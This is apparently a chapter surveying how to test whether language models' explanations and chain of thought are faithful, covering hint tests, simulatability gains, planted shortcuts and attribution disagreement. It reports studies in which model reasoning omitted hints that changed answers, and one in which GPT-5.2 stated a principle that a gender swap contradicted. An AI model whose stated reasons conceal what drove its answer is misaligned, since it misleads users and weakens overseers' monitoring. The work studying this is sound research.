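Researchers use a similar test on written reasoning, also called chain of thought. Instead of an arbitrary word, they add a hint that points to a particular answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, the hints included a suggested answer in the question and worked examples whose correct option was always A. Chen and colleagues used such hints in 2025 and concluded that written reasoning is useful for monitoring a model but not reliable enough on its own.

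Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small chat models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. They first recorded each model's normal answer, then hinted at a different, randomly chosen option. The hint was either a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata in the prompt, or black squares marking an option. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.

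In every setting, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases, and for metadata and black squares it almost never did. A second language model labeled whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and its labels matched the researchers' only 80% of the time, so small differences between settings mean little.

The test keeps only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so it has the same loophole as the insertion test. A model that mentions every hint, including those it doesn't follow, would get a perfect score. An evaluator can close the loophole in the same way, by also counting mentions when the answer does not change and computing phi.

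### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over many components and any short text about it has to leave things out. They give three kinds of evidence.

The first comes from other tests of the reasoning that did not mention the hint. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint. In another test, they trained the model to forget one step of the reasoning at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

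This shows that the reasoning often contributed to the answer, but it can still leave out what led the model there. A model might take the professor's suggestion, write an argument for that option, and then rely on the argument. The reasoning would pass both tests, but the user wouldn't learn that the model argued for that option because the professor suggested it.

Secondly, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. If $n$ responses switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance is

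$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint and 16 responses, this came close to 0.9 for the Gemma model but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For metadata and black squares, extra responses made little difference.

They take the rise as a sign that the missing mentions were due to incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses, independently each time, has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. The figure of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a model that usually doesn't mention the hint, and most users read only one response. The method also increases the number of responses, not their length, so it doesn't show that the reasoning left out the hint for lack of space.

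The third and strongest kind of evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence a hint has through the reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. This analysis showed that reasoning could carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. An evaluator can try a simple version by giving the model the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote with the hint. If the model still chooses the hinted option, the reasoning is enough to produce that answer. If it returns to its original answer, the hint also acted directly, and the reasoning left out something decisive.

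Parcalabescu and Frank raise a different objection, that a model may not detect that the hint influences it and so can't be expected to report the influence. This seems more plausible for black squares in worked examples than for a professor's stated opinion.

Both objections are good reasons not to call the omission deceptive or treat the rest of the reasoning as worthless. They matter much less to someone who reads the reasoning to find hidden influences. For that purpose, leaving out the hint is a failure even if every sentence is accurate and the model could not have done better. I would report the result as an omission rate for a particular kind of hint, and use "unfaithful" only where the stated reasons turn out not to support the answer.

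### When few answers change

The second problem with hint tests grows as models become harder to mislead. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 questions with hints to an older and a newer model (invented numbers):

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switch to the hint | 400 | 10 |
| Switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint | 120 | 1 |
| Mention rate among switched answers | 30% | 10% |
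| Share of all questions without an unmentioned switch | 72.0% | 99.1% |

The newer model looks nearly perfect in the last row, although it mentions the hint less often than the older model when it follows one. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes that such scores saturate when answers rarely change, and therefore also reports the mention rate among changed answers. That rate is the better measure, but with one mention in ten cases, its 95% interval runs from about 0% to 45%. Those ten questions may also be unusual, for instance because the model already had low confidence in its answers to them.

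A larger sample helps with the first of these difficulties. Estimating a mention rate near 30% with a standard error of five points takes about 84 switched answers, or 8,400 questions if 1% of answers switch. The evaluator can detect smaller effects by measuring changes in probability, as the original correlational test does. But Siegel and colleagues found fewer intermediate effects when models wrote their explanation first, because the models were then more confident in their answers. The evaluator could also choose questions on which the model is uncertain, but the result would then apply only to such questions.

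When a model ignores a hint, its reasoning need not mention it, so these cases don't show whether the model would disclose an influence that did affect it. Other influences may still affect its answers. Siegel and colleagues cite work on eight recent models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, which found that race, gender, religion and the formality of an applicant's writing affected the decisions without appearing in the explanations. Influences like these are a better choice for testing models that no longer follow a professor's suggestion. Siegel and colleagues also suggest tasks in which a model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information its instructions tell it to ignore, which would give it a reason to hide how it decided.

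## Testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model

A hint test shows whether an explanation mentions one influence that the evaluator chose in advance. Readers often want to use an explanation more broadly, for example to predict what a chat model that turned down one loan application would do with the next. Simulatability measures how well an observer who is given the explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. The test needs only the model's text, and it still works when models stop following hints.

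### Comparing predictions with and without the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of the test on classifiers. In forward simulation, people study examples of the model's behavior and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that input.

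A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which reveals its output, so Hase and Bansal never asked people to predict an output that an explanation had given away. They balanced the model's right and wrong classifications so that people would gain nothing by giving the true label. People had to predict every output, because a method could otherwise score well by covering only a few easy inputs. Everyone also made a first round of predictions without explanations, a baseline that no earlier study had included.

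The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who made over 2,100 predictions. Without explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on income records. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on income records (95% interval about 2 to 20) but by only 1.0 on reviews. A method that compares the input with similar stored cases raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the other 18 comparisons reached significance, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The round with explanations came second, so practice may account for part of any gain. A control group that repeats the task without explanations would measure that part.

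Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will infer that it would also answer yes for penguins. If it answers no, the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. Asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no.

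The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators then inferred an answer only if the explanation settled it, using ordinary knowledge for anything it left out. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" settles whether pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" does not. With $C^*$ for the set of questions that an explanation $e$ settles, $h_e(x')$ for the reader's inference and $o_{x'}$ for the model's actual answer,

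$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question therefore scores low.

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4 on yes/no questions that need several facts. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer made little difference. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a very bad explanation.

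However, precision doesn't show how much a normal explanation helps a reader predict the model. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, and average precision was 79.8%. If the models were about as accurate on the follow-up questions, a reader who ignored the explanations and gave the right answers would have predicted about 76% of the models' answers. The explanations may have added very little, or a lot for readers who did not know the answers. Measuring their effect would require a run in which readers predict the models' answers without seeing explanations.

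### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include that run and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. The explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors, net of any new ones they caused. A fall from 0.70 to 0.67 gives an NSG of −0.10. The measure becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is high, since a rise from 0.95 to 0.96 gives 0.20.

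The study covered 18 chat models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model chose between two answers for cases from seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and self-driving cars that must hit one of two groups. For the first six, the researchers turned table rows into short descriptions. Each counterfactual was another real row that differed in at most two features, such as a patient who was ten years older and had higher cholesterol. The researchers generated the car scenarios from a template. They used 1,000 pairs per dataset, or 7,000 in all.

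Five language models acted as readers, and four of them were also among the 18 under study. Each reader received the original case, the studied model's answer to it and a new case. It then predicted the model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last column is the share of cases in which all five readers were wrong when given the explanation.

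| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
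| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The predictors could not have done well just by knowing the right answers, because the models' answers matched the datasets' labels only about 58% of the time. Gains rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, but not among the proprietary models.

Averaging across tasks hides large differences. Across models, NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. All four Gemma models had negative gains on the dilemmas. The gain for the 12-billion-parameter version was −30.4%, which means a predictor did better without that model's explanations. An average that includes medical records is therefore not a reliable measure of whether explanations help on ethical questions.

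Mayne and colleagues also applied the measure to saved checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family. NSG stayed flat or fell up to the final base model, then rose overall during post-training, reaching 34.3% for the largest reasoning version. The exception was training on ordinary instruction data, which lowered the score below the preceding checkpoint's. The overall rise fits the higher patching scores of chat models in the previous section, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

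For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the raw reasoning did, even though they were shorter, averaging 135 words compared with 722. The raw reasoning may contain more information, but the predictor has to find the relevant part.

### A principle that did not survive a swap

In one of the car dilemmas, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, so that staying on course would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

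A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted no swerve in either version. Gender seems to have decided the answer, but the model answered each version only once. Repeated sampling would show whether it reliably spares the women or chooses at random when the numbers are equal. In another dilemma with equal deaths, GPT-5.2 called its choice arbitrary. The principle would be a poor explanation in either case, but only a consistent difference would show a gender preference.

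Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in about 6% to 15% of cases. They don't require any predictor to have been right before reading it, so these cases include some errors that the explanation didn't cause. Counting the predictions that changed from right to wrong would better measure how often explanations mislead.

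On the income task, these failures were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, and no more common when race, sex or age changed. This is some evidence against a general tendency to hide the use of protected characteristics, though it doesn't rule out individual cases. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an explanation that mentioned neither race nor marital status, then changed its answer when those two features changed.

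Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it. A predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% and 34.9%.

### What the gain measures

An explanation can improve predictions by showing how the model decides or by correcting a predictor's systematic error. When the input changed but the model's answer did not, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a new answer 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. All five predictors showed this tendency to some degree. A fixed sentence such as "small changes rarely alter this model's answers" might provide some of the same benefit without describing how the model decides. An evaluator can test this by giving that sentence to a control group of predictors and reporting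 how often repeating the original answer would be right.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations added 11 to 12 points to the accuracy of the three open predictors, but only about 5 points to that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which started from a higher baseline. The gains still differ after normalising by the same formula, at about 33% to 36% for the open predictors and 23% to 24% for the other two. An NSG value therefore depends on the set of predictors as well as the model being evaluated. The ranking of the 18 models was fairly stable across predictors, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

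### Do models know something about themselves?

If any sensible explanation helped readers predict a model as much as the model's own explanation did, the improvement would show nothing special about self-explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023), a simulatability benchmark, points out that a sound argument for the right answer can help someone predict a model that is usually right, even if the argument's source knows nothing about the model's internals.

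Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family, where available, and excluded predictors related to the models involved.

| Family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another family's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
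| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every family, predictors did better with a model's own explanations than with another model's, and all the differences were statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude gave weight to her salary, position, age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when they saw its own explanation, and all five got it wrong when they saw Claude's.

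Explanations from another model family produced between 88% and 95% of the gain in predicting the model, so most of the benefit comes from reasons that capable models share. The remaining difference is real, but Mayne and colleagues interpret it strongly when they conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves.

The remainder has at least two other possible sources. One is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which it can reread without introspection. This can't be the only source, because Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off.

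Stable tendencies are harder to rule out. A model that generally treats short tenure as a warning sign will mention tenure in its explanation and also respond to tenure in the next case. The explanation then predicts its behavior because both reflect the same tendency, even if the model has no access to how it reached this particular decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such access is possible, since a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. Stable tendencies could produce the measured advantage even if they are right. They would also fit the earlier finding that models could not locate the point at which their own answers would change.

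The comparison is also a weaker test than it sounds, because the other models were explaining their own answers, not the reference model's. A stronger test would use an outside model that first studied, say, 50 of the reference model's decisions and then explained the next one. If self-explanations still did better, the case for privileged knowledge would be much stronger.

### The choice of counterfactuals

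Mayne and colleagues kept their counterfactuals close to the original because, they argue, distant ones test something else. In an example based on Chen and colleagues' data, a model says that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what it believes about dollar bills, which the explanation can't be expected to cover. In their own tests on Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as they allowed more features to change. *ALMANACS*, by contrast, tests on questions unlike those the predictor has studied, because a predictor could otherwise succeed by interpolating between known answers. Near cases are better suited to understanding one decision, and distant ones to finding out how far its explanation generalises.

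When text isn't in a table, the counterfactuals have to come from another source. In one test, a language model made them by rewriting questions from a social bias benchmark. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main study. The subject may explain the lower scores, since the car dilemmas also scored low, but so may the different method of making counterfactuals.

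Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several kinds of follow-up question on one dataset. Language models wrote some of the questions without a set method. Others changed a premise, replaced a key term, replaced a quantifier such as "all" with "some", or added background facts. The kinds of question on which explanations helped most depended on the language model used as the judge. With a weaker judge, questions that replaced a key term most often showed the largest gain. With a stronger judge, questions with changed quantifiers were among those with the largest gains, and explanations helped much less on questions with added facts because the judge already predicted those answers well without an explanation.

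### Longer answers

Predictions are easy to score when the questions are yes/no, but most answers from chat models are longer. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, ask whether an explanation lets a reader predict what the output will contain. They split the explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include quotations". If a new article contains all of these elements, precision is the share of them that appear in the model's summary of that article.

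With human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 on news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 on medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill better than a decision that depends on detailed knowledge. A small detail can reverse medical advice, such as when someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a caffeine supplement. The method also worked less well on medical suggestions, where GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news summaries.

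These figures have no baseline without explanations. That matters for the summaries, for example, because almost any summary includes the key event, and a reader would expect it without being told. One remedy, which builds on a suggestion by Chen and colleagues, is to show readers the model's real output among several decoys and ask which one the model wrote. If readers do this with and without the explanation, the evaluator can compute NSG for outputs of any length. The decoys have to be good summaries that differ in the respects the explanation mentions, or readers will spot the real one by its quality.

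### Human readers

Most of these predictions came from language models, which may use explanations differently from people. Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers on explanations by GPT-4. The volunteers saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it. Each kind of follow-up had 100 questions.

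| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Premise changed | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Background facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Key term replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quantifier changed | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.614 | 0.634 |

Explanations raised accuracy by two points, an NSG of about 5%. If the two rounds were independent samples of 700 predictions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Hong and Roth count both changes as benefits, but the rise in confidence looks more like a warning sign, because people who had been suitably unsure became sure without becoming much more accurate.

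The volunteers' comments help explain this. They predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to change a right prediction to a wrong one. For example, one volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

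The language models gained far more from explanations, about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because these judges could decline to guess. Some of their scores were below 50%, which suggests that a declined guess counted as an error. If so, an explanation could raise a judge's accuracy just by making it more likely to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but their annotators followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. Results from machine predictors are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary readers will learn.

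### Spotting wrong answers

Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes are different skills. A reader may correctly predict that a model will repeat a wrong answer and still believe that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026), who found that people were often persuaded by self-explanations even when the answer was wrong. They also cite Ajwani and colleagues (2025), who call this effect "adversarial helpfulness".

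A study of this effect has to report right and wrong answers separately. Suppose people decide whether to accept a model's answers, with these invented results:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if one answer in five is wrong | 74% | 81% |
| Correct decisions if half the answers are wrong | 65% | 60% |

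The explanations make people accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Because most of the answers in the test are right, this raises the overall score and makes the explanations look helpful, even though people now reject only a quarter of the wrong answers, down from half. With a more accurate model, the score would be higher still, even though readers would be just as bad at catching its errors.

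### Ratings and usefulness

People's ratings of an explanation do not seem to measure whether it helps a reader predict the model, although ratings are easier to collect than predictions. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation improved counterfactual predictions. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.02 between precision and ratings of plausibility. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because they could only roughly estimate each explanation's precision from about six usable follow-up questions.

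Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that the usual ratings ignore expertise and legitimate disagreement. A medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor sees faulty reasoning in it, so an average of both groups' ratings describes neither group. Annotators who judge whether a post is hate speech may choose different labels for different good reasons, and comparing an explanation with a single human one treats all but one of these reasons as errors. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed only modestly about plausibility, with a correlation of about 0.38, although this could reflect carelessness as well as real differences of opinion.

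They propose that evaluators also measure whether explanations help people act. In a study of decision support, for example, one group would work with explanations and another without. The evaluator would compare the two groups' accuracy, time, workload and calibration, and how often each group wrongly overruled the model. Explanations could also help non-experts interpret the output of other methods, or give a group arguments for several sides of a question.

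An explanation can look useful and still be false. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They see usefulness as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it. Yet they also recommend that people assess self-explanations as arguments, rather than value them for showing how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are compatible only if we distinguish two ways of acting on an explanation. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, and the argument may be good even if it played no part in the model's answer. But a loan applicant who reads that her income was too low, and spends a year raising it, needs the explanation to be true of the model. For her, the right test of usefulness is to resubmit the application with the higher income and see whether the answer changes.

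## Testing the faithfulness measure itself

Evaluators need to check a faithfulness measure on cases where they already know the correct explanation. Ordinary model answers have no known correct explanation, so researchers build such cases. They plant a rule in a model by training or editing it, confirm that the model follows the rule, and check whether an explanation that names the rule scores better than one that doesn't.

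### Shortcuts planted in classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed a test of this kind for feature attributions. Earlier evaluations had recommended different methods because each used a different stand-in for the truth, such as human judgement or changes in predicted probability. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
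2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the labels to match. Add these texts to the training data, and make a test set in which every text contains a shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model has learned the shortcut and that the second can't do without it.
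5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every attribution method.
6. Count how many of the shortcut tokens come out on top.

Step 4 establishes the known answer. On texts with planted shortcuts, the models trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. The models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so the other words in those texts did not reveal the label.

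Bastings and colleagues tested a transformer (BERT) and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. They planted single tokens, tokens that affect the label only if a second token is also present, and pairs of tokens whose order determines the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for one set of long film reviews.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
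|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 damaged copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient gives each token a list of numbers, which the method has to reduce to one score. Treating the list as a vector and using its length as the score found nearly all the shortcuts in BERT, while averaging the numbers found well under half, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out.

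Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut needed two. A method that finds simple shortcuts can miss harder ones, so an evaluator should plant several kinds. These results come from a single training run and concern tokens that determine the label by themselves, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many words.

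### Rules that a model has to state

A planted rule can also test self-explanations. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave language models strings of five words or digits, labelled "True" or "False" by a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to classify new strings and, in a separate task, state the rule. To check that a model followed the intended rule and not a similar one, the researchers altered the strings in 15 ways, for example by changing "paris" to "parisian".

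For each model, the researchers kept the three types of rule that it classified best. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72% of cases, GPT-3 in 7%, and a smaller model, Curie, in 1%. Those models are long out of date, but a second experiment is still instructive. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified strings, including altered ones, with over 90% accuracy for ten types of rule. It then stated the rule correctly in none of 200 cases. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten types.

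GPT-3 had learned to follow a rule without being able to state it. But the known answer is less certain here than in the classifier experiments. When Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of alteration, Markdown formatting, out of the training data, accuracy on it exceeded 90% for only three of the ten types. The model may have been following rules slightly different from the intended ones, which would partly explain why it couldn't state the intended ones.

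### Ranking measures on edited models

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava use planted answers to test the measures themselves. Suppose that one version of a model takes Rihanna for a researcher and another takes her for a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both answer no. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. A good measure, applied to the first version, should give this explanation a higher score than "Rihanna is a lawyer". Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

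$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{i \in Z} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(e_i) > F(e'_i)\bigr]$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs, $F$ the measure, $e_i$ the faithful explanation and $e'_i$ the unfaithful one.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting the false fact into the model's context, and constructed the explanations themselves. Four of the measures alter the written reasoning and record how the model's answer changes. If the reasoning is faithful, cutting it short, replacing it with dots or adding mistakes should change the answer, but paraphrasing it should not. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

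| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cut short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Mistakes added | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Reasoning paraphrased | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
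| CC-SHAP on reasoning | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP on later explanations | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.50, the result of guessing. No measure beat guessing in all eight settings. Paraphrasing came closest, doing significantly better in five. On multi-step questions, no measure did significantly better than guessing, though with only 200 pairs the standard error is about 0.035. Replacing the reasoning with dots favoured the faithful explanation in only 28% of the fact-checking pairs on Gemma, so an evaluator relying on this measure would usually have picked the unfaithful one.

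The scores in the last two rows are low partly because the formula gives no credit for ties, and a yes/no measure often gives both explanations the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each explanation would score only 0.25. The insertion test probably could not have scored above zero, because an explanation written in advance can't mention a word that the evaluator inserts afterwards. Giving half credit for ties would raise the coin-toss score to 0.50. A measure that rates the faithful explanation higher in 8% of pairs, the unfaithful one higher in 2%, and both the same in the rest would then score 0.53 instead of 0.08.

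The planted answers need checking too. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half the analogy pairs. The highest score in the table, 0.939, comes from the analogies, so neither it nor Qwen's 0.318 is good evidence of whether CC-SHAP works.

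The results also depend on how the researchers plant the fact. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its context, the score for the measure that replaces the reasoning with dots fell from 0.824 to 0.459 on fact-checking. They still report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores and conclude that the editing method makes little difference. That correlation comes from two measures that score near zero with both methods. Across the other six, their figures give a correlation of −0.37.

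A similar test on a chat model has fewer of these problems. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to approve any refund request that mentions a gift. The evaluator confirms this on pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention a gift. For each of 200 approvals, the evaluator uses the measure to score an explanation that cites the gift and one that cites damage to the item. If the gift explanation scores higher in 130 cases, lower in 30 and the same in 40, the measure's score is (130 + 20)/200 = 0.75, counting each tie as half (the numbers are invented).

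This is worth repeating with a rule about something absent, such as approving every request that does not mention a discount code. A deletion test can't confirm an explanation that cites this rule, because the request contains no discount code to delete. A measure that does well on the gift rule can therefore still miss reasons that depend on something being absent.

### What disagreement between methods shows

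Explanation methods often disagree, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid the work of planting rules by running several methods and trusting whatever they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a later survey, 86% of responses about how to settle a disagreement either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said the respondent had no answer.

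The researchers also compared six methods on a news article classifier. They looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, which is about a quarter of an average text. Feature agreement is the share of these words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both lists. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

Rank agreement can be low even when two methods choose nearly the same words. If one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every remaining word moves down a place. Rank agreement is then zero, although the lists share 10 of their 11 words. The baselines for a 44-word text are the values for two random rankings, a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. Even so, the methods clearly differed. The highest feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues mention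 for this classifier is 0.61, between two closely related gradient methods.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the scores for "not" in the five-word review showed. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They are right about the definitions, but an evaluator with a specific purpose, such as finding a shortcut, can use a planted answer to find out which method serves that purpose better.

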